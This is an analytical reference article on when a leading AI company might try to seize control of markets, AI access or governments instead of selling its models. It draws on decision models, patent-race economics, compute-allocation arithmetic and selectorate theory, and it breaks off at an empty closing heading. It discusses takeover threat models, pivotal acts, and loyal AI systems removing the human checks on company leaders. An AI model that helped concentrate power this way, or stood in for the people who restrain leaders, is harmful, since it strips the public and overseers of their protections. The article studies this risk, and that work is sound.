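# When a Leading AI Company Would Have Reason to Seek Control Instead of Selling Its Technology

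## Why AI companies usually sell, and what it would mean to seek control

The few companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all sell access to them, charging by subscription or by usage. The leading company is whichever one has the most capable systems at a given time, including any it hasn't released. In theory, it could instead keep its best systems to itself and use them to gain control, meaning the power to decide what rivals, markets or governments may do, whether or not they consent.

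Profit-seeking firms tend to sell a new technology widely instead of using it to dominate others. Call that tendency commercial restraint. Five conditions might break it for a company far ahead in AI:

- winner-take-all returns, where the first or best firm gets nearly everything and the second gets little;
- AI that can replace the people the company depends on;
- fear of what a rival would do with the same technology;
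- the argument for a pivotal act, a deliberate action with AI that permanently changes the world's prospects, usually by preventing anyone from building dangerous AI;
- founders who want something besides profit.

### The ordinary case for selling

Revenue pays for the computing power that keeps a leading firm ahead. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its accounts in October 2026 ahead of its stock-market listing, so its finances are easier to see than most firms'. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported revenue of $16.28 billion for the first half of the year, about 80% of it from business customers who pay by use. Over the same six months, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on computing to serve customers and about four times as much, $9.7 billion, on computing and infrastructure to develop future models.

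The company has also promised to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing, or as much as $750 billion including chip leases, and it must pay much of this even if its customers use very little. Its customers have made few such promises, and many can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. $475 billion is more than fourteen years of revenue at the first half's pace, and about seven years at the pace of the third quarter, for which *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives revenue of $16.8 billion. The financial pressure is less immediate than these sums suggest, since Mowshowitz also counts $131 billion on hand out of $141 billion raised. Anthropic could therefore probably survive a bad year, though it could not give up its customers permanently.

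Wide use also improves the product. Customers run into failures that a company's own testers miss, and their spending shows which abilities are worth improving. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano contributed a broader argument for selling to Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He argued that a technology is useful in proportion to the scale at which people can deploy it, so a small group that invents one usually sells or leases it. If the group hoards it, the rest of the world does more research and overtakes the group. Grace gave the example of a lone inventor of writing, who might have seen it as a route to power but would still have done better to share it.

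An attempt to dominate would put all of this at risk, along with the goodwill of suppliers, staff and investors, who can all hurt the company. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through 2029 for access to its supercomputers, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and SpaceX builds language models that compete with Claude. Large projects have always needed many workers, who have to be convinced that the work is good, or at least acceptable. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, gives the Manhattan Project's 130,000 employees as an example. Investors might also object, because they bought a claim on future sales.

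An AI company also needs legal permission to operate. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, and in February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported Anthropic's warning to investors that the continuing dispute could lead customers to delay or drop purchases, and listed nationalization among the political risks. That dispute was over terms of use, and a company that sought power over the government itself could expect a harsher response. In the comments under Grace's post, Christiano judged that an economically dominant firm was significantly more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to start taking the world's resources without serious repercussions.

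The case for selling is strong, but it relies on competition. The research group Forethought argued in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that competition pushes companies to sell better products sooner, to more people and at lower prices. A single project with no rivals would lack that pressure and could more easily keep its most advanced systems to itself. It could still earn a great deal by selling older ones at a high price.

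In July 2026, Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argued that AI companies may do better to keep their best models and sell only the products they build with them. Companies also do not always spread a technology for immediate returns. In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) studied firms that publish models openly for others to build on. They estimated that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs, and that longer-term considerations play a central role. A firm may therefore give its technology away now to strengthen its position later.

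### Three degrees of control

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Imogen Stead and Hamish Hobbs borrow the sociologist Max Weber's definition of power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, including when others resist. A company might have that ability over a market, a technology or a state, and these are very different aims.

Market dominance is the mildest degree of control. A dominant firm sets prices and terms, and its decisions determine which businesses built on its models survive. A firm can reach this position through ordinary selling. After Anthropic moved into specialised applications such as legal and financial work, shares in RELX and Thomson Reuters fell. Brookings, the Washington think tank, called the sell-off probably an overreaction but had no doubt that Anthropic had entered its own business customers' markets. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's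 chief executive, has said that he is somewhat uncomfortable with how much power has concentrated in companies like his, "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Fortune, 2026). Market dominance would also have to grow much further before it resembled rule, since no company earns as much as 1% of world output, by 80,000 Hours' figures.

Power over who may build or use advanced AI goes further, because a firm that had it could deny rivals the chips or permissions they need, perhaps by persuading a government to do it, and could reserve the best systems for whomever it chose. Amodei listed some sources of this power in a January 2026 essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He wrote that AI companies control large data centres, train the most advanced models, know best how to use them, and in some cases have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people. His list does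 not include the supply of hardware, which other companies dominate. Stead and Hobbs put Nvidia's share of AI chip sales at 83% in early 2026, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's share of the most advanced semiconductors at around 90%. Today a model developer would need the cooperation of another company or a state to cut off its rivals' chip supply.

The furthest degree is political power over a state or the world. Most arguments that a company could gain such power rely on recursive self-improvement, a repeating loop in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. 80,000 Hours describes how the first project to automate its research might pull rapidly ahead, though it adds that rivals might start their own loops while still close behind the leader, or that the process might fizzle out. A strong loop would end in superintelligence, which Bostrom's *How Long Before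 Superintelligence?* defines as an intellect that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field, including scientific work, wisdom and social skill. Somebody would have to decide whose instructions such a system follows. The most obvious arrangement gives the project's governing board the final say, and Forethought's *AGI and World Government* concludes from this that the first project could become a de facto world government.

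A firm in that position would hold what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder overcome all opposition if it chose to. Whether a lead is large enough depends on what everyone else has at the time. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that dominating others may be much harder than threatening to destroy them, since the holder may also need to be safe from attack. Having the most capable AI is not enough either. Grace observed that if many customers run copies of a model for their own purposes, the model may do most of the world's work while its developer controls very little of that work.

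In 2014, Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he found conceivable but unlikely. Anthropic's research computing alone now runs at nearly $20 billion a year, and on the same arithmetic a team with that budget would need a rise of roughly 500-fold. That is still enormous, and the arithmetic ignores how the rest of the world would respond.

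Pursuing this kind of lead is also an ordinary business plan. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as making recursive self-improvement, or "closing the loop", the core of its strategy, and as warning that the company will lose to rivals if it fails to do this. Outsiders who see a company automating its research therefore learn little about whether it plans to sell the results or use them to take control.

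### When an attempt would pay

"Rational" here means choosing well given one's own aims and beliefs, even if the aims are bad or the beliefs are false. A chief executive who wrongly believes that a competitor is about to enslave the world, and who acts sensibly on that belief, counts as rational.

A simple piece of accounting, devised for this reference and not drawn from the literature, helps to keep the considerations apart. It has six terms:

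- V_S is the value of continuing to sell;
- V_C is the value of control to those who decide;
- p is the chance that an attempt at control succeeds;
- L is the loss if it fails, on top of the sales forgone;
- D is the harm if a rival gains control;
- d is the amount by which the attempt lowers the chance of that harm.

If the deciders keep selling, they get V_S. If they make the attempt, they get V_C with chance p, lose L with chance 1 − p, and reduce the expected harm from a rival by dD. The attempt pays when pV_C − (1 − p)L + dD is at least V_S, which rearranges to:

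p ≥ (V_S + L − dD) / (V_C + L)

Suppose a firm's leaders value control five times as much as selling, would lose as much from a failed attempt as they would gain from selling, and do not fear rivals. With V_S = 1, V_C = 5, L = 1 and dD = 0, the threshold is 2/6, or 33%, so they should try only if they think they have at least that chance of succeeding. The table changes one term at a time.

| Change from the starting case | Threshold for p | Condition that could cause it |
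|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | |
| V_C rises from 5 to 50 | 4% | Winner-take-all returns; founders with aims beyond profit |
| dD rises from 0 to 1 | 17% | Fear of a rival; the argument for a pivotal act |
| L falls from 1 to 0.2 | 23% | AI that replaces the people the company depends on |

Some conditions affect more than one term. Winner-take-all returns also lower V_S for a firm that expects to come second. AI that replaces a firm's staff and partners leaves fewer people who can obstruct the attempt or punish the firm if it fails, which raises p and reduces what the firm would lose by failing. Recursive self-improvement might raise both p and V_C.

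Unlike the others, the rival term can lower the threshold to zero, which happens in the starting case when dD reaches 2. Suppose the leaders believe that a rival's victory would be a hundred times as bad as their own commercial success would be good, so that D = 100. An attempt that lowers the chance of a rival's victory by two percentage points is then worth making even if it cannot win control. The term can also be negative, if an attempt would frighten rivals into moving faster. If dD is −1, the threshold rises to 50%.

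### Where the accounting can mislead

The values in the formula are subjective, not sums of money. People are reluctant to bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, and Bostrom lists this reluctance among the reasons humans don't press a decisive advantage, according to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*. If a second fortune is worth as much to its owner as the first, such a bet has V_S = 1, V_C = 2 and L = 0, and the threshold is 50%. If the second fortune is worth only a tenth as much as the first, V_C is 1.1 and the threshold is 91%. The executives of a leading AI company are already very rich, so more money should not tempt them much, but V_C is not limited in this way for a founder who wants to decide the future of humanity.

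A company's leaders can easily overestimate their chance of success, because they know their own systems far better than the defences other people would mount. The chance may be hard to judge even in hindsight. Readers of Grace's post disagreed about whether the United States could have dominated the world with its first atomic bombs. One thought it might have, and another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its army, territory and industry to Germany. Errors do the most damage where the threshold is low. With V_C at 50, leaders who put their chances at 5% when the truth is 1% will seek control when they should not. If several firms each estimate their chances, the first to act is likely to be one that guessed too high.

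The formula also compares a single attempt now with selling forever. Real firms can sell this year and reconsider next year, with more money and better models. Part of V_S may therefore be the value of a later attempt, and a firm that sells for that reason is only postponing its attempt.

The largest simplification is to treat a company as a single decision-maker. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's founders hold a special class of share that lets them largely run the company, and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust that oversees it. All these people have different amounts to gain and lose. Suppose an engineer's position after a successful takeover would be worth 1.5, and the salary and prison sentence at stake are the same as in the starting case. That engineer should refuse to help unless the chance of success is at least 80%. Leaders willing to try at 33% therefore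 need help from people who would refuse at those odds. Stead and Hobbs note that company leaders have always had to rely on boards and senior executives, and that loyal AI systems could reduce or remove that reliance.

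## Economic models of winner-take-all returns

Since the 1970s, economists have studied winner-take-all competition with models of patent races, in which several firms look for the same invention and the first to find it gets the whole reward. The models show why firms might spend enormous sums to be first with a new kind of AI. But the models end when one firm wins, so predicting whether the winner will sell the invention or keep it requires a separate calculation.

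### Patent races

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, described a race among identical firms. Each firm pays an amount x at the start. The payment buys a rate of success h(x), meaning the chance of making the discovery in any short period, and a bigger payment buys a higher rate. The winner earns V a year from then on, and everyone else earns nothing. If a is the combined rate of success of a firm's rivals, and r is the rate at which the firm discounts future income, its expected profit is:

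(V / r) × h(x) / (a + r + h(x)) − x

V/r is what the prize would be worth if the firm won it today. The fraction reduces that value to allow for the chance of losing and for the wait.

When more firms join a winner-take-all race, each spends less because its chance of winning is smaller. The first success still comes sooner because more firms are trying. The firms also spend more than would be best for them as a group, because each ignores how its spending reduces the others' chances.

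In a simplified version of the model, the prize is worth $100 billion, each firm's rate of success is proportional to its spending, and no firm minds waiting. Two firms will then spend $25 billion each. Three will spend about $22 billion each, or about $67 billion in total, and ten will spend $9 billion each, or $90 billion in total. The firms would do better as a group if they spent almost nothing, because one of them would still eventually win the same prize.

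Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, also found that competition in research can push innovation past the level that is best for society, and that firms may choose projects with too little risk. They also showed that, under certain conditions, a monopolist gains by innovating before potential competitors do, and the monopoly persists. The usual explanation is that keeping a monopoly is worth more to the incumbent than a share of a competitive market is to a newcomer.

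In Loury's model, no firm can pull ahead, because a firm's past research has no effect on its present chance of success. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and colleagues, 1983) points this out and studies races in which a firm can get ahead. In its model, a follower with no way to jump past the leader gives up, even if its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's. Whether it can jump ahead depends on the technology and on what the firms know about each other's progress.

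A leader that reveals its progress may persuade rivals to quit, but it may also show them how to catch up. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016), which models a race with an intermediate stage, lists reasons for disclosure from earlier work, such as showing strength and driving out risk-averse competitors. Earlier work also generally found that disclosing an intermediate success helps the inventor's opponent. An AI company that is far ahead therefore has reason to publish its test scores, so that rivals know about its lead, and to keep its methods secret.

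The economist Li Gan (2026) applied this kind of model to three AI labs in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Faster research improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize but also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would hit all three, and each lab counts only its own share of that added risk. In the model, the racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They would take 69 months under a common rule that served their joint interest, and the contest for the prize accounts for most of the difference. If every lab published its findings at once, none could get ahead, and all three would slow to the 69-month pace.

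Gan took the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would put half their computing power into research. The result therefore shows how strong the competition would have to be to produce that speed, but not that real labs face incentives this strong. The model also leaves revenue from customers out of the labs' payoff, so it cannot show whether they would rather sell their technology.

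### Selling computing power or using it

A chip can't serve customers and train the next model at the same time. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" that it allocates among research, customers and internal use. Anthropic also says that demand has historically exceeded capacity. Selling more therefore leaves less computing power for research, at least until the company gets more chips.

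Suppose the firm would earn a profit of s by selling the output of one more unit of computing power. If it used that unit for research, its chance of finishing first would rise by Δp. Finishing first is worth G more than finishing second. The firm should hold the unit back when:

Δp × G > s

G is a difference, so a large AI market does not necessarily make G large. If second place in a $10 trillion market pays nearly as much as first, G is small and the firm should sell its technology.

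In a simple example, two equal firms each have 100 units of computing power. A unit earns $0.2 billion if the firm sells its output, and a firm's chance of finishing first equals its share of all the units the two firms devote to research. If G, the gain from finishing first, is $40 billion, each firm will put 50 units into research and sell the output of the other 50. At that point, one more research unit raises a firm's chance of winning by half a percentage point, which is worth $0.2 billion, the same amount the unit would earn from sales. If G is $80 billion or more, both firms put all their units into research and sell nothing. Each still has a 50% chance of winning, as it would whenever the two devote equal amounts to research, but each has given up $20 billion in sales.

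A large lead weakens this motive. Suppose one firm's research becomes three times as productive, while both still devote 50 units to it. Its chance of winning is now 75%, and another unit adds only 0.375 percentage points, so the firm would rather use that unit than sell it only if G exceeds about $53 billion. The follower's calculation changes in the same way. Firms therefore have the strongest reason to withhold units from sale when they are evenly matched, and a leader that is sure of winning needs some other reason to stop selling.

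The rule also treats money as something to enjoy later, but a firm can spend it on more chips. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in nearly $7 of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing to serve customers. Sales have other costs, and the next dollar spent on computing would surely earn less than the average one, but a firm with returns anything like these can do more research by selling some of its output than by keeping all of it. Dwarkesh Patel's interview with Dylan Patel, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (2026), discussed how the two companies can outbid other buyers for computing power because they earn more from it. Selling to customers can therefore also take chips away from rivals.

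This advantage disappears near the end of a race. Revenue that arrives after the race ends cannot help a firm win it, and money cannot buy chips that nobody has made yet. At that point, how much the firm loses by continuing to sell depends on how quickly research responds to extra computing. In Gan's scenario, a lab that cuts its research share from 50% to 25% finishes in 22.1 months instead of 18. The delay is short because the lab's stock of chips keeps growing. A lab could accept four extra months if it had a comfortable lead, but not if a rival were two months behind.

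Leading firms already use most of their computing power themselves. According to Gan, at least 73% of the computing spending in one frontier lab's 2026 accounts did not serve paying customers. The small part that serves customers brings in money to pay for the rest, so this does not show that firms are retreating from selling.

Withholding a model differs from withholding chips because a company can sell access to an older model while keeping the newest for its own researchers. It gives up only the extra money customers would have paid for the newest model, which may be little if no competitor has one as good as the older model. In return, rivals cannot train their own systems on the newest model's answers. A company with a secure lead may therefore keep selling a great deal while withholding its best model.

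### When price competition discourages selling

Price competition normally forces firms to sell better products, but in theory it could keep them all out of the market. A toy example comes from the debate over whether Western countries should have a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. In the example, a company must spend $10 million on monitoring, interfaces and documentation before it can offer its model to anyone. If it is the only seller, it takes in $100 million. If two or more companies sell, they undercut one another until the price covers only the cost of running the model, and each loses its $10 million.

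Each company would most like to be the only seller, but would rather have no sellers than several. They might therefore all decline to sell without discussing it, provided that each expects the others to punish any company that starts selling.

Without that threat, the arrangement is unstable, because a company gains $90 million by starting to sell when nobody else is selling. If two companies decide independently, the stable outcome is for each to sell with a probability of 90%, which leaves only a 1% chance that neither does. The example's costs also don't resemble those in a market where one firm earns billions of dollars a month. And the first company to sell may keep its customers after better rivals appear, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. Fixed costs alone are unlikely to stop AI companies from selling, though they could matter more if each release became much more expensive.

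### Patel's case that release is losing its appeal

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that as AI speeds up the leading lab's research, the lab will have much more to lose and less to gain from releasing its best models. He wants a rule that ties internal use to public release, because he expects the labs' own incentives to discourage release.

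Releasing a model takes staff time. Before a release, a company has to build safeguards against misuse, design a product, secure the model on its partners' cloud services and deal with lawyers and publicity. It also has to train the model in skills that customers want but researchers do not need, such as making animated videos. None of this work is new, but it delays research, and each month of delay means more lost progress as research speeds up.

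Releasing models also carries political risks. Patel expects AI to be able to take over some white-collar jobs completely within a year or two. If every release then threatens another group of workers, the company may fear a harsh reaction from the public or the government. It would attract much less attention by improving its models in private.

Patel argues that a lab will earn far more in the long run by reaching superintelligence first than by selling a little more use of its current models. According to his figures, reproduced in *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026), Anthropic itself now accounts for about a third of all Claude use, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year, and more than 70% of the company's computing power goes to training, experiments or its own use of Claude. Patel concludes that these companies are really in the business of recursive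 self-improvement, serve customers along the way, and will eventually no longer need them.

In the rule above, costlier releases lower s and a bigger prize for finishing first raises G, and both changes favour holding back. The argument is weaker on timing. Anthropic took in slightly more revenue in the third quarter of 2026 than in the whole first half, so its own use of Claude has not grown at the expense of sales. It has also promised hundreds of billions of dollars to computing suppliers, and could do without customers only if investors paid those bills or its AI earned the money another way. Secrecy is politically risky too, since a powerful system that a government cannot inspect may alarm it more than one on public sale.

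### A few winners, or none

Patel's figures come from a leaked letter by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a hedge fund called Situational Awareness. *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'* (Dina, 2026) describes the letter, which is dated 24 November. Aschenbrenner predicts that most of today's companies will lose their value as AI advances toward superintelligence, and that a few frontier AI companies will form an oligopoly with the power to charge high prices.

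An industry in which three firms can all charge high prices is less extreme than winner-take-all. Second and third place are worth a lot, so G is smaller than one would expect from total profits, and each firm has more to lose by risking its business. An investor could earn high returns from such an industry even if no firm in it had an economic reason to seek control.

Aschenbrenner's record helps only a little in judging the forecast. Dina reports that his fund lost 65% in the third quarter but was up 88.5% for the year through September. Dina also reports that the fund is betting on Anthropic, so he stands to gain if investors share his view. The Economist's *Leopold Aschenbrenner's letter is wacky—and important* (2026) treated his letter to clients as a summary of how much Silicon Valley and Wall Street now disagree.

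Others expect the companies that build the models to keep little of the gain. Manidis and Roberts (2026), in *The Commanding Heights*, argue that new frontier models become commodities within months. They think lasting wealth goes to whoever holds the scarce positions that AI must pass through to be useful. They point out that Gutenberg went insolvent, and that the people who made the great railway fortunes had never built a locomotive. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), a scenario analysis, suggests that a country could similarly get most of the economic value without building the leading models. It could run open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and pay for premium models only where it needs them.

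*Who Will Make Money on AI?* (Gertz and Kilcrease, 2026) leaves open how much of the market "good enough" AI will take. It counts a company's internal use as one of four markets for its models, alongside businesses, consumers and governments. This helps explain why a firm might hold back its models, since it will use more of its output internally whenever that earns more than selling. If outside prices collapse because models have become commodities, the firm has less reason to sell. But its rivals would then have equally good models, so it could do little with its own that they could not.

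### From months to capability

The value of finishing first depends partly on how far behind the second firm is. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) observed that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of each other for the previous couple of years. She argued that a lead of that length could become a vast difference in capability once AI greatly accelerates research.

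Suppose one firm is three months ahead of another, and some measure of useful research output doubles every year. The leader then has 19% more output. If output doubles every month, the leader has eight times as much, and if it doubles every week, about 8,000 times as much. With a three-month lead, the ratio between the firms stays constant if the growth rate is steady, so the leader's advantage grows only while the growth rate is rising.

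Gan's scenario assumes this pattern. The racing labs take about 15 months to get halfway through the model's capability index and only three more to finish, so a lab three months behind would be at the halfway mark when the leader finished.

All this assumes that the follower stays the same number of months behind. It might close the gap by copying the leader's methods or hiring its staff. It might also fall further behind if the leader's AI does better research or the leader buys up the available chips.

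### Could one company outgrow the world?

A growing technical lead might turn into a growing share of the economy. Tom Davidson explored this in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). When two economies grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes never change. Davidson considers what happens if AI lets economic output produce more workers, which produce more output, so that growth keeps speeding up. His simplest equation is:

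Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is an economy's starting size, t is time and k sets the strength of the feedback. A larger economy grows faster under this equation. If one economy starts twice as large as another, it is eleven times as large by the time it has grown tenfold, because the smaller one has not yet doubled.

Countries that trade grow as a bloc, so a single country would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else together. Davidson takes most seriously the objection that others can copy what the leader discovers. He notes that when OpenAI announced o1, an early reasoning model, the announcement and one graph were enough to make similar systems much easier to build. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replied that AIs in a data centre are easier to stop from leaking secrets than a whole industry of people. On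 that view, even a small nation with a long enough head start could outgrow the world, provided nobody attacked or blockaded it.

Davidson thinks a company is less likely than a country to succeed, though he calls the idea surprisingly plausible. The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, which would give it nearly all the world's quality-adjusted intellectual labour. It would then have to acquire more than half the world's physical capital, such as factories and machines, before a rival caught up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion in physical capital, so a company that began with $1 trillion and had nine months would have to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion.

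Davidson's original guess was that physical capital would double about once a year after AGI. At that rate, $1 trillion becomes $1.7 trillion in nine months, and reaching $400 trillion takes more than eight years, even if the rest of the world doesn't grow. He later judged the faster doubling more plausible because he came to think the relevant AI would be the far more capable kind that exists just after a rapid burst of software progress. His case also depends on the government not intervening, although it would have strong security reasons to do so.

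He thinks diffusion would be less of a problem for a company than for a country, because a company can more easily refuse trades that would spread its technology. A country's firms compete to sell abroad, so its government would have to block many of those sales to stop the spread.

### Whether leads are widening

The strongest recent evidence of acceleration comes from one company, OpenAI. In November 2026 it published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly its base models predict text they have not seen, in this case the company's own code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. If a rival followed the same path three months behind, the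 difference in loss between the two would now be about seven times as large as before. But OpenAI's data do not show whether its rivals have also sped up, and there is no simple conversion from lower loss to useful abilities.

Google DeepMind has given two accounts of its progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), the lab reported in October that it saw no significant acceleration. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The lab attributed one unusually strong model to extra computing power and investment. A month later, in an interview covered by The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader of the lab, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.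 Both accounts could be true if AI's help has only offset the growing difficulty of research, so that progress would be slower without AI but is not accelerating.

Publicly available models understate the lead of the company with the best unreleased model. *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D* (Brinton, 2026) uses a METR chart to estimate that Anthropic's internal models averaged about 5 points ahead of its public ones on the chart's capability index between February and September 2026. This average does not show whether the gap was growing. Comparing Anthropic with its competitors would also require figures for their unreleased models.

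The best open-weight models, which are Chinese, remain some months behind the best closed ones. When a company releases its weights, every competitor can build on them, which limits what the leader can charge for abilities it had a few months earlier. Amazon released an open-weight model, Ergo, in December 2026. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's coding test, compared with 85% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but cost a tenth as much. Many buyers will accept a weaker model at that price.

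Prices for a given level of ability are also falling quickly. Epoch AI (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, an ability that costs $1 to use today will cost about 28 cents in six months. A firm with a six-month lead therefore has only a short time to charge for each new ability before it becomes cheap, and must keep advancing to maintain its profits.

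Followers do not necessarily catch up when computing gets cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) argues that more efficient training lets more developers reach any given level of performance, but also lets every developer reach a higher level with the same budget. The biggest spenders therefore find new abilities first, which may give them a temporary monopoly, and they can stay ahead even as older abilities spread.

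In their model, this advantage ends once a system does a task so well that further improvement doesn't help. Followers then catch up, as they did in recognising handwritten digits. In direct contests, such as financial trading or litigation, a tiny advantage can remain valuable because the reward comes from beating an opponent. Pilz and colleagues assumed constant spending in their basic model, but the leaders have kept spending more, which could widen the gap.

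The evidence fits an industry in which old abilities spread quickly and a few rich firms repeatedly reach new ones first. OpenAI's data suggest that the lead could soon matter more, but none of the evidence shows one firm steadily pulling away from the others. The main reason to doubt this conclusion is unreleased models, where a widening lead would appear first.

### A monopoly that sells

A company can win an entire market without wanting control. Patent races usually end with a monopolist who sells the product at a high price. An AI monopolist would have many opportunities to sell, because factories, raw materials and manual workers are spread around the world. Davidson gives the example of AI systems instructing German workers on how to make robots with their existing machines. If several AI companies compete for that business, the German firms may keep most of the gains. A single supplier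 could take most of the gains, but it would still have to sell to those firms to get them.

In the previous section, leaders needed only a 4% chance of success to make an attempt at control worthwhile when V_C, the value of control, was 50. That assumed they could get no more than 1 by selling. But if winner-take-all returns make a commercial monopoly worth 50 as well, a leader who can win it by selling has no reason to try to seize control. The choice then depends on the chance that ordinary selling will secure the monopoly. The table keeps the loss from failure at 1, leaves out fear of rivals, and assumes that a firm without the monopoly gets nothing.

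| Chance that selling secures the monopoly | V_S | Threshold for attempting control |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 100% |
| 50% | 25 | 51% |
| 10% | 5 | 12% |
| 0% | 0 | 2% |

Winner-take-all returns thus give a company little motive to seek control if its lead is secure, but a strong motive if it expects to lose. The dangerous case is a company that has the best AI today and expects to lose its lead soon, because it has the means to attempt to take control and can no longer expect to earn much by selling its technology. A follower that is sure to lose has the same motive but much less chance of success.

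Even a worried leader has milder ways to defend itself. It can buy up chips, outspend newcomers on research, tie its models into products that customers find hard to leave, or keep selling on terms that favour its own products. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) models when a single dominant AI provider would profit from giving worse service to customers that compete with it. Such treatment is a form of market control, and competition authorities have dealt with similar cases involving operating systems and search engines.

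Taking control must therefore offer something that a commercial monopoly cannot. It might protect the company's profits, which a government can tax, regulate or seize and a rival can end with a better model. Some leaders may also want results that no customer would pay for. A purely commercial firm would want only the protection, and would have to weigh it against the risk that an attempt to take control would lead the government to seize its profits.

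## What happens when AI replaces customers, workers and partners

Leaders who want more than a commercial monopoly need other people to help them, or at least not to stop them. Engineers can resign, customers can leave and suppliers can cut off computing power. Political scientists have studied how such dependence restrains rulers, and several recent works examine how much of that restraint would remain if AI could replace those people.

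### Why rulers look after some people and not others

*Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2008) models how leaders stay in office. The selectorate is everyone with a real say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader needs. A leader stays in office by giving coalition members at least as much as they could expect from a rival.

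The leader can reward them privately, with money or offices, or can pay for public goods such as roads, courts and a free press, which benefit everyone. The spending has to fit a budget:

R + N × t × f(g) ≥ p × g + W × z

On the right, g is the amount of public goods, p is their price, W is the size of the winning coalition and z is the private reward to each member. On the left, N residents pay tax at rate t on what each produces, f(g), which rises with public goods. R is income that needs little work from citizens, such as oil revenue or foreign aid. The leader keeps any surplus.

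Suppose a leader must give each coalition member benefits worth $1,000, and a public good worth $1,000 to every resident costs $1 million. A leader with a coalition of 100 is better off paying them privately, for $100,000. Paying a coalition of 5,000 privately would cost $5 million, so a leader who needs that many supporters is better off buying the public good, which also benefits the rest of the population.

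Members of a small coalition are also more loyal, because they are less likely to keep their place under a new leader. Someone who helps a challenger into office has only a W/S chance of a lasting place in the new coalition, where W is the size of the coalition and S is the size of the selectorate. That chance is 0.1% if the leader needs 100 supporters out of a selectorate of 100,000, and 50% if the leader needs 50,000.

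Oil income lets a ruler treat the public worse. A free press and freedom of assembly make an economy more productive, but they also help people organise a revolt. Suppose two rulers each take in $100 million and owe their coalitions $80 million, and a crackdown on these freedoms would halve tax revenue. A ruler who relied on taxes alone would be left with $50 million and could not pay the coalition. A ruler with $90 million from oil and $10 million from taxes would still have $95 million. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found in their data that, under revolutionary pressure, governments with oil or aid income cut public goods and were more likely to become more authoritarian, while governments without it provided more public goods and democratised.

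The evidence on coalition size is weaker. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, argued that the 2003 book that set out the theory used a statistical method that omits relevant variables, which biases its results. Some of the effects attributed to coalition size may therefore come from other features of democracy. Even if this criticism is right, the simpler claim that leaders tend to neglect people they don't need could still be true.

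The theory also applies to companies, with the chief executive or founders as the leader. The main difference is that engineers, customers and investors can usually leave a company, while citizens can rarely leave their country, so leaving is the best way for these groups to put pressure on a company's leader.

### The resource curse applied to AI

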